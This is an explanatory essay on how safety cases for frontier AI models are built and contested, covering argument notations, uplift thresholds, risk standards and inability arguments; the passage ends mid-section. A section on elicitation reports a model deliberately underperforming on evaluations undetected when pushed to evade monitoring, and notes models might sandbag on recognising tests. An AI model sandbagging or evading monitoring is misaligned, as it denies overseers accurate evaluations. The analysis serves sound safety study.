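# Safety cases for AI systems: how safety claims are argued, supported and contested

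## What a safety case is and how one is laid out

A safety case is an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The developer normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then looks for faults in it, and a decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator, relies on the result.

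### The four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what would count as safe enough. In their example, a model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. They expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as requiring the model to stay below a certain level of capability. The top claim of the case is that a particular model meets the objective. The arguments break that claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

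Evidence is the observable facts that support the smaller claims. For AI, much of it comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it can't do the task unless the testers worked hard to get its best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it can include training the model further on worked examples of the task. Expert judgement and records of company procedures also count as evidence.

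The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds: which model, who may use it and how, and which safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. The example from Buhl and colleagues covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, and it allows for a year's progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Scope is hard to define for frontier models in general, because people use them for almost anything and nobody can check every situation.

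### Why a checklist or a test report is not enough

A safety case has to justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable by explaining how the steps the developer took lead to it. A compliance checklist only records the steps, such as running the recommended tests or following the design standard. A developer can complete every item and still release something dangerous if whoever wrote the list overlooked a hazard.

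The need for an explanation also separates a safety case from a report of test results. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of hard biology questions correctly. Whether that is reassuring depends on how well untrained people with a search engine do on the same questions, and on whether answering them has much to do with the dangerous task. A safety case has to argue both points, which a test report can leave open.

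Many developers already publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which the company will take further precautions. A safety case can draw on the framework by arguing that a given model stays below the thresholds. Buhl and colleagues add that it must then also justify the thresholds, by arguing that a model below them is safe enough for the release the developer plans.

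A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Buhl and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and some of that knowledge is hard to pass on even under a duty to disclose. The technology also changes too fast for regulators to specify sufficient precautions in advance. A further reason is that if regulators had to prove danger, ignorance about a new model would count in its favour. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer, who has the best information, also wants the system to be judged safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate cases may sometimes get past reviewers, since review relies on judgement.

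Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older practice of prescribing design rules and checking compliance, and safety cases spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence and aerospace, and later to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) applied them to advanced AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) started a research programme on safety cases the same year. It took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

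### Toulmin's model of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how people defend claims in fields where strict proof isn't possible, using the law courts as his model. A sceptic may first ask what facts a claim rests on, and may then ask why those facts bear on the claim. Toulmin called the answer to the second question the warrant.

A developer might claim that its model, M, gives novices no meaningful uplift in making a biological weapon. Uplift is how much using the model raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task, compared with a stated baseline, which here is a novice with ordinary internet access. In this example, the developer has run a trial in which two groups of people without training in biology attempted harmless exercises, one group with M and the other with only the internet. The exercises are proxy tasks, which are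 safe, measurable substitutes for one that nobody may test directly. Toulmin's six elements for this argument are as follows.

- Claim: M gives novices no meaningful uplift in making a biological weapon.
- Data: novices with M completed the proxy tasks about as often as novices with the internet alone.
- Warrant: if M does not help novices with these proxy tasks, it will not help them with the real one.
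- Backing: specialists who know where such attempts usually fail judged that the proxy tasks demand the same skills.
- Qualifier: very probably, for M in its released form, over the coming year.
- Rebuttal: unless the novices never learned to use M well, or M performed below its ability because it could tell a test from ordinary use, or real attackers would combine M with tools that the trial left out.

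Two people can accept every figure in the trial report and still disagree about M because one doubts that the exercises resemble the real task. They disagree about the warrant, so more data of the same sort will not settle the matter. AISI makes a similar point about red teams, groups that a developer asks to attack its own system. A red team's failure to break a safeguard supports a claim of safety only if the team was capable and had good reason to try, which must be argued separately. The safety-case literature also has a descendant of the rebuttal, called a defeater, which is a specific doubt that, if true, would make a claim false or cut its link to the evidence.

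### The same example in two notations

Toulmin's scheme covers a single step of an argument, but a safety case has dozens of steps, and the backing for one warrant is often itself a claim that needs data. Engineers therefore draw the argument as a tree, in one of two standard notations.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of node: goals, strategies, solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications. A goal is a claim that the case has to establish, a strategy is the method of breaking it into smaller goals, and a solution is a reference to evidence, such as a data set or a report. One kind of connector links a node to those that support it, and the other attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications to the node they qualify. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

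Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses only the three kinds of node in its name. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Safety case template for frontier AI* because readers new to such diagrams find it easier. They use two kinds of argument node: decomposition, which splits a claim into claims about its parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar, measurable thing. An argument node's assumptions appear next to it as side-claims.

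The claim about M, with only its laboratory branch worked out, looks like this in the two notations:

| Piece of the argument | GSN node | CAE node |
|---|---|---|
| M gives novices no meaningful uplift in making a biological weapon | Goal | Claim |
| M as released, for one year; a novice is a person without training in biology | Context | No separate node; part of the claim's wording |
| Consider planning and laboratory work separately | Strategy | Argument (decomposition) |
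| M could help a novice only at these two stages | Assumption | Side-claim |
| M gives no meaningful help with planning | Goal | Claim |
| M gives no meaningful help with laboratory work | Goal | Claim |
| Infer this from performance on proxy tasks | Strategy | Argument (substitution) |
| The proxy tasks demand the same skills, in the judgement of specialists | Justification | Side-claim |
| In the trial, novices with M did no better than novices with the internet alone | Goal | Claim |
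| The trial report | Solution | Evidence |

The notations differ mostly in how they treat material surrounding the main line of reasoning. GSN separates assumptions from justifications, though an author who doubts an assumption can turn it into a goal and argue for it. In CAE, both become side-claims, which look like any other claim and so prompt readers to ask what supports them. The word "argument" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies across the literature. In CAE it means a single link in the tree, while Buhl and colleagues follow GSN usage and mean the whole hierarchy of claims.

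Clymer and colleagues draw their trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and can attach a probability to each node. In the AISI article *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list which notation better suits frontier AI as an open problem, and acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for such a system. AISI has doubts about how much structure is worth having, because most of the crucial details will rest on scientific debate about experiments.

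### Steps that entail and steps that only make probable

In some steps of the tree, the premises are meant to entail the conclusion, so that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. For example, if M could help a novice only with planning or laboratory work, and M helps with neither, then M does not help.

Both sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false, because two uplifts that are each too small to count as "meaningful" can combine into one that does. Suppose, for illustration, that uplift is meaningful when it multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.5 or more. M might multiply the chance of getting through the planning by 1.3, and the chance of then getting through the laboratory work by another 1.3. Neither uplift would be meaningful, but the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. For the sub-claims to entail the top claim, the developer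 would have to hold each stage to a stricter limit of about 1.22 (the square root of 1.5), or argue about the two stages together. Goemans and colleagues face the same difficulty when they split cyber risk into separate scenarios, and they openly state their assumption that the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

The step from laboratory work to proxy tasks is of a different kind, because M could fail to help with the exercises and still help with the real work, however well the specialists chose them. The trial result makes the claim more probable but doesn't prove it. The same is true one level down, where the report describes a limited number of people but the developer wants to make a claim about novices in general. Buhl and colleagues therefore give reviewers two jobs. One is to check whether the sub-claims imply the claim above them, which mostly means looking for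 a missing case. The other is to judge whether the evidence at the bottom is strong enough, which is a matter of degree.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, refine the division. They distinguish deduction, where premises entail the conclusion; induction from observed cases; statistical estimates of a rate; analogy with a system already in safe use; and abduction, which reasons from a failure to its most likely cause. Their table of argument types lists arguments from a model's built-in limits under deduction. That seems right only for the upper part of the tree, because in practice the support for "M cannot do this" is a record of failed attempts, and reasoning from such a record is inductive.

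### Evidence with no argument above it

Feakins and colleagues object to one node in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues. The template divides the risk of cyberattacks into conventional and novel attacks. It breaks the claim about conventional attacks down into attack scenarios, then proxy tasks, and then test results. It supports the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues hold that leaving out an argument between this claim and its evidence misses a core feature of the notation, which is meant to explain why evidence supports a claim.

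The objection to placing evidence directly under a claim is too broad as a rule about diagrams, because what matters is how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. In the table for M, the trial report also sits directly under a claim, but little is missing because the claim restates what the report records. Feakins and colleagues also attach solutions directly to goals in their GSN case study.

The point has considerable force for novel attacks, as applying it to M shows. Suppose the developer doubts that planning and laboratory work are the only stages at which M could help. It adds a third branch, "M gives no meaningful uplift by any route that nobody has foreseen", and supports it with proof that staff monitor how people use M. The missing warrant would be roughly that any unforeseen route would show up in the monitoring, and that the developer would act before anyone had finished a weapon.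 Once written down, this looks doubtful, because a novice could collect M's advice in a week and work from it offline for months. If the developer has released the model for anyone to copy, it also cannot take the model back, a difficulty that Goemans and colleagues themselves raise about open-source systems.

Even a sound warrant of this sort could show only that the developer would catch the harm in time through monitoring and response, not that M gives no uplift. The branch would be an argument from safeguards inside a case that is supposed to rest on what the model cannot do. The same is true of the novel-attack branch in the original template. Goemans and colleagues supply part of the reasoning in their prose, where they explain that nobody can test for attacks nobody has imagined, but this leaves a gap that an explicit argument node would have exposed.

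### Families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four families, based partly on whether an argument rests on the AI system being unable to cause harm or on its developer being able to stop it.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures in place around it.
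- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in the order listed as systems become more powerful. Control arguments cover measures against both dangerous users and a model that acts dangerously on its own. When the measures keep people from misusing a capable model, "safeguards argument" is a more precise name. "Disposition argument" is a plainer name for a trustworthiness argument.

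The claim about M is an inability claim, so it needs a trial in which M helps the novices as well as it can. If M refused to answer their questions, the two groups could get equal results even if M were able to help someone who got round its refusals.

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, published a wider classification in January 2026. It combines inability and control arguments into one of six families, called "capability-oriented". The others are demonstrative arguments (each layer of protection meets its own criteria), comparative ones (the system is no worse than a baseline), risk-based ones (the estimated risk is below a threshold), causal ones (the developer found and removed the cause of an earlier failure) and normative ones (the system conforms to a recognised standard). They also classify claims and evidence, and they deliberately let the categories overlap. The scheme's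 advantage is that it describes how an argument reaches its conclusion, whereas Clymer and colleagues describe why the harm would not happen. M's case is both an inability argument and a comparative one, since uplift is by definition a difference from a baseline.

Lee and colleagues put a model that lacks a capability and a model whose training makes it refuse under the same subheading, "intrinsic". This loses a distinction that the trial has to respect for M. Their list of ten argument types also has no entry for deference.

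Lee and colleagues' own worked example shows the use and limits of a comparative argument. An AI model replaced one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts, and the developers tested the arrangement on 200 synthetic bids. The average inconsistency rate was 3.0 percent for pairs of humans and 2.8 percent for pairs of one human and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse, which is fair given the small gap. There were no correct scores to compare with, so the result carries over any faults the human pairs had.

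They find the same weakness in less careful form across the 112 studies. Comparative claims often name a baseline without specifying how safe it is or how large a difference would be too large. Many cases do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, and at most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release. The claim about M has the first of these faults as long as "meaningful" has no agreed size.

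## What is claimed: meaningful uplift and acceptable risk

Before anyone can test the claim that M gives novices no meaningful uplift, the developer must specify five things: who receives the help, with what task, compared with what baseline, how much improvement counts as meaningful, and what access they have to the model. Two developers can make the same claim and mean different things on all five. Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June with two versions of one model, show how much these choices matter. Claude Fable 5 is on general release, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few vetted partners.

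### Five things to fix

The first choice is who receives the help, because a finding about novices can't be assumed to hold for experts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people who already knew more. It judged Claude Sonnet 5's uplift "limited" for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up experts.

A claim about uplift could concern making a known weapon or inventing a new one, and it could cover the whole project or one stage. Teams in one trial of Mythos 5 reported the most help with delivery and dissemination, and the least with acquisition and production. A developer who tested only production would therefore get a more reassuring result than one who tested delivery and dissemination.

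The baseline for uplift could be internet search, an older model or a rival's model. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, its predecessor Mythos Preview scored 0.57, and human experts averaged 0.221. Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor but far better than the experts. Scores on questions don't measure uplift, but the result of an uplift trial depends just as much on the choice of baseline.

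When developers define meaningful uplift, they most often leave open how large it must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The same increase can also look large as a ratio and small as a difference. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the chance triples but rises by only 0.2 percentage points. If ten people try, expected successes rise from 0.01 to 0.03; if a thousand try, they rise from 1 to 3. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many people would try.

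Access covers the safeguards, the time allowed, the tools attached to the model and the user's skill in prompting it. In most of its human trials in biology, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and gave participants web search and research tools. The results are evidence about what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, but they are little evidence about what an ordinary user of Fable 5 could do.

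One of these trials shows how a single result can support one version of a claim and refute another. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, developed scenarios on paper for a catastrophic biological attack. Three versions of the claim "no meaningful uplift" follow. Each compares such a team using the model without safeguards to the same team without the model, and they differ only in how much help counts as meaningful.

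1. The model does not noticeably help the team with any stage of the plan.
2. The model does not help enough for the team to produce a plan free of critical gaps.
3. The model does not multiply the team's chance of carrying out the attack by 1.5 or more.

The teams reported moderate-to-high uplift at most stages, which refutes version 1 if their reports are reliable. Scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan, which supports version 2, though only five teams took part. Version 3 is unresolved because nobody carried out the plans and Anthropic describes no comparison group for these teams.

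### How three companies word their thresholds

Companies make most of these choices in the capability thresholds of their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant level from version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table compares the wording for chemical and biological weapons.

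| Threshold | Who receives the help | Task | Baseline | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | "tools available in 2021" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Developing a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Not stated | "enable" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | "significantly help" |
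| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel weapon, end to end | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Reference scenarios | No generative AI | Additional "expected harm at severe scale" |

None of the five quantifies the uplift. CB-2 is the most specific because its footnotes add detail. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists it would otherwise need number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level also has a second route, which involves no uplift and can't be tested in a trial with volunteers. A model reaches the level this way if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering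 or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

DeepMind's wording differs in kind from the others because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. A laboratory trial alone cannot measure it, but it is closer to what people care about.

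### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true because CB-2 requires that a model substitute for a scarce specialist, and a model can raise a team's chance of success without doing that.

Suppose that a well-funded team without a world-leading specialist has a 2 percent chance of developing a novel weapon. Its chance rises to 10 percent with the model, or to 30 percent with a recruited specialist and no model. (These figures are invented.) The model makes the team five times as likely to succeed, which is a significant increase, but it doesn't substitute for the specialist. A team that already has such a specialist might go from 30 to 45 percent with the model, which is also dangerous but isn't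 substitution either.

The evidence for the verdict is mixed. In a harmless exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift over working without it, but it does suggest that specialist knowledge matters less once everyone has the model, which is close to what CB-2 is about. However, Anthropic's testers found that the model rarely produced novel approaches and sometimes carried out plans in which it had detected flaws. Since CB-2 covers the whole path from design to deployment, a serious weakness at one necessary stage keeps a model below it if the team cannot compensate. Anthropic called the judgement "much less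 clear" than for earlier models, and said that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The verdict also depends on which version of Anthropic's threshold is used. In version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, the upper threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, as METR records. One of its examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". Anthropic now believes that Mythos 5 can probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, so it would be hard to argue that the model falls below the old threshold. The current wording took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the system card. Anthropic described the change as a "clarification of the intent" of its earlier threshold, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies'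 policies.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, and there is a reasonable case for the new wording. A model that replaces scarce specialists could let many more groups attempt a novel weapon, while one that speeds up existing programmes helps only those few. But a safety case built on the new threshold doesn't cover existing programmes, so the developer needs a separate argument about them.

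### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it, and absolute risk is the total. The gap between them grows as more companies release similar models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and that the first capable model raises it to 3 in 1,000. Nine rivals then release similar models, each of which adds only 0.1 in 1,000 because attackers could already get comparable help. The total is now 3.9 in 1,000, nearly four times what it was without AI. Each rival can correctly report a small marginal risk. The first developer can now do so too, because withdrawing its model would change little while the other nine remain available. Most of the increase is therefore missing from the developers' marginal risk figures.

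The argument for the marginal measure is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding M deprives legitimate users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development proceeds, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

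The argument for the absolute measure is that people are exposed to the total risk, whoever contributed to it. A moving baseline also lets each release make the next one look harmless. Fixing the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, prevents this. The claim that models give no meaningful uplift then becomes harder to support as they improve, as it should if the purpose is to notice rising danger.

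Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to publishing regular risk reports that analyse the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, and to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. If risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must compare its models with competitors', explain what part the comparison played in its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the risk report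 needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Otherwise the decision falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves room for a marginal argument. It says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last check is also marginal because it considers only the risk that the adjustment adds.

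These rules usefully make a marginal argument visible, but they don't set a level of total risk above which no one may add more. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfectly measured risk needs a standard to judge it against. Engineers and regulators use three main kinds.

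A numerical limit is the simplest to state. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the regulator for workplace safety, has treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public as intolerable. That limit suits a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but applied to all eight billion people it would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year. For AI it makes more sense to limit the frequency of catastrophic events, as Buhl and colleagues do with their one-in-ten-million figure. It must still be clear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them combined. If fifty models each just met it and their risks added up, the total would be 1 in 200,000 a year. The larger difficulty is evidence, because no feasible trial is large enough to show that a risk is as low as one in ten million.

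British safety law mostly relies on a different standard, under which an operator must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that the operator may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a precaution costs C and prevents expected harm worth B, the operator must adopt it unless C is greater than k × B, where k is well above 1. When it is unclear whether a precaution is worth its cost, this weighting favours adopting it. The regulator normally treats a risk above the intolerable level as unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

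Suppose a better filter on M would cut the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people by 1 in 100,000. That prevents an expected ten deaths a year. If the regulator values each at $10 million and sets k at 3, the developer must install the filter unless it costs more than $300 million a year. If the true reduction is 1 in 10 million, that threshold falls to $3 million. The test therefore gives a clear answer only when someone can estimate the reduction, and estimates for rare catastrophes can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The cost must also include the value of the legitimate work that the filter blocks. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its new safeguards sometimes stop harmless requests and are stricter than ideal. ALARP is still useful where nobody can estimate a total risk, because it requires the developer to explain why it did not adopt any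 given precaution that was available.

The third standard is comparison with an existing system. French railways have used a rule that a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces. The rule works when the old system has a long record and the public has in some sense accepted its risks. Neither condition holds for a rival's model released six months ago. Using that model as the standard also brings back the moving baseline, since a developer could justify each model by comparing it with the previous one.

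The companies' own standards don't fit neatly into any of these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. For novel weapons, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 to be "low, but higher than for any previous model". Without a stated limit, readers cannot tell how many more such increases the company would accept.

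### Who may set the level

At present, developers mostly decide what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in ordinary cases. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds, but lets them choose the definition.

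Developers have a good claim to be heard on the facts because of their inside knowledge, but knowing the size of a risk gives nobody a special right to decide that other people should bear it. Most people exposed to a pandemic would have no contract with the developer and no vote on its board, and the developer earns money from the release. Both points favour giving the decision to a public body that answers to the people at risk, as in other industries where accidents can harm bystanders. But a national regulator answers only to its own public, and a pandemic would cross borders.

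Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. The developer would still write the safety case and gather the evidence, but would no longer choose the level of risk the case has to meet.

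## The argument that a model is not capable enough

An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety argument because it needs no claims about how well filters work or how the model tends to behave. It has to hold even with every safeguard switched off. Developers mostly relied on inability arguments in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues published their template for safety cases about cyberattacks.

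Its difficulty is that it needs an upper limit on what a model can do, while tests supply a lower one. A model that completes a task can do the task. When a model fails, the fault may lie with the model, the test or the testers. The developer therefore has to argue that failure on the test means inability in the world, and in the template that takes five premises:

1. The threat models cover the serious routes to harm.
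2. The proxy tasks are no harder than the real steps they stand for.
3. The tests drew out the model's full ability.
4. The scores fall below the threshold.
5. The margin below the threshold covers later improvements in tools and prompting.

### Covering the routes to harm

Each threat model in the template combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. Goemans and colleagues use the example of a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They rank attackers in seven tiers, from complete novices to well-resourced states. A model gives uplift if it lets an attacker perform like someone in a higher tier. The tier above the data analyst's is people with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

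Nobody can test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" threat models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The list of threat models may still have gaps because governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which should help with methods those authorities already know.

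The "easiest" rule assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models, a weakness that better information about attackers would not fix. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail the easy scenario and still help with a difficult one. Developers can reduce this risk by also testing a sample of harder scenarios, though this makes testing more expensive.

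Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their tiers measure skill but not scale. Under their definition, a model that lets an attacker hit a thousand targets instead of ten gives no uplift if the attacker's skill stays the same.

### Choosing proxy tasks

The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or a model must retrieve a hidden string of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, the testers need to know how well non-experts and junior professionals do on the same exercises with only an internet search.

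Making the exercises harder than a real attack is a worse error than making them easier, because a dangerous model can fail them and look safe. Exercises that are too easy will at worst raise a false alarm about a harmless model. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to pick tasks its model does badly on. They propose having outsiders check the selection, or following a common standard for such tasks.

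A proxy task can be too narrow, or a model can fail it for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated attack on industrial control systems that this Anthropic model could not complete. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the parts that involved ordinary computing. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. Scoring each stage separately would at least show where a model stopped.

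Testing a model alone can understate the risk, since an attacker can supply what the model lacks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a simulated network attack run with three levels of help. No model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan, but several succeeded reliably when testers gave them part of the solution. The failures are good evidence that these models couldn't carry out the attack for someone with no expertise, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't do so for someone able to write the missing part.

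### Drawing out the model's full ability

How hard testers must work depends on the attacker they are considering. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but for a state, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best methods available, including extra tools, software that lets the model work through many steps, and further training on worked examples. The testers should continue until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a state may have better training data than the developer, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues reply that the developer can set a cautious threshold, so that the model would still not be dangerous if an attacker got somewhat better performance from it.

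Testers' budgets also limit elicitation. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in its simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this cap understates what they can do. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but for an inability argument, testers should spend at least as much as the attacker in the threat model could.

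A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be able to do this. They expected training on successful examples to expose hidden ability unless the model had made a sudden leap in capability. Developers can look for such leaps by tracking how ability grows from one model in a family to the next. Goemans and colleagues conceded that this training can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model or if what it learns does not carry over to new tasks.

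The possibility that a model could deliberately underperform in evaluations is less speculative now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Because the tests were set up to provoke this behaviour, the result is evidence only that the model is able to do it. Whether a model would do the same unprompted, perhaps on recognising a test, depends on its disposition. An inability argument for a model like Astra therefore needs a premise about disposition, which such arguments are meant to avoid.

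### Scoring below the threshold

Refusals can make a model score below a capability threshold that it would otherwise exceed. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed for laboratory work with biological threats, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Reporting only the first score would have placed Astra below the threshold because of its safety training. Developers can avoid this problem by counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, or by testing a version of the model without that training.

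Testing a model only a few times can also give false comfort. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 6 percent of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup>). Attackers can also keep trying. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). This is why it matters that OpenAI gave its agent 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise.

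### Leaving a margin

People keep finding better prompts and building better tools for a model after its release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public rankings of AI agents to see which improvements work. They again recommend a cautious threshold, because some people will keep their improvements to themselves.

A developer who uses the same safety margin to cover both attackers' private data and undisclosed improvements in tools is counting it twice. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and scores 40 in testing. If private data would add 12 points and better tools another 12, the margin of 20 covers either gain alone, but if the gains add up, the model reaches 64. The developer has to set a margin large enough for everything the tests might have missed, and most of those things have no good estimate.

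### How a premise expires

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", shows how quickly a true premise can become false. The exercise has 32 steps, ends with full control of the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Until April 2026 no model had finished it, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. A developer could have cited these results as evidence that its model could not carry out a whole attack without human help.

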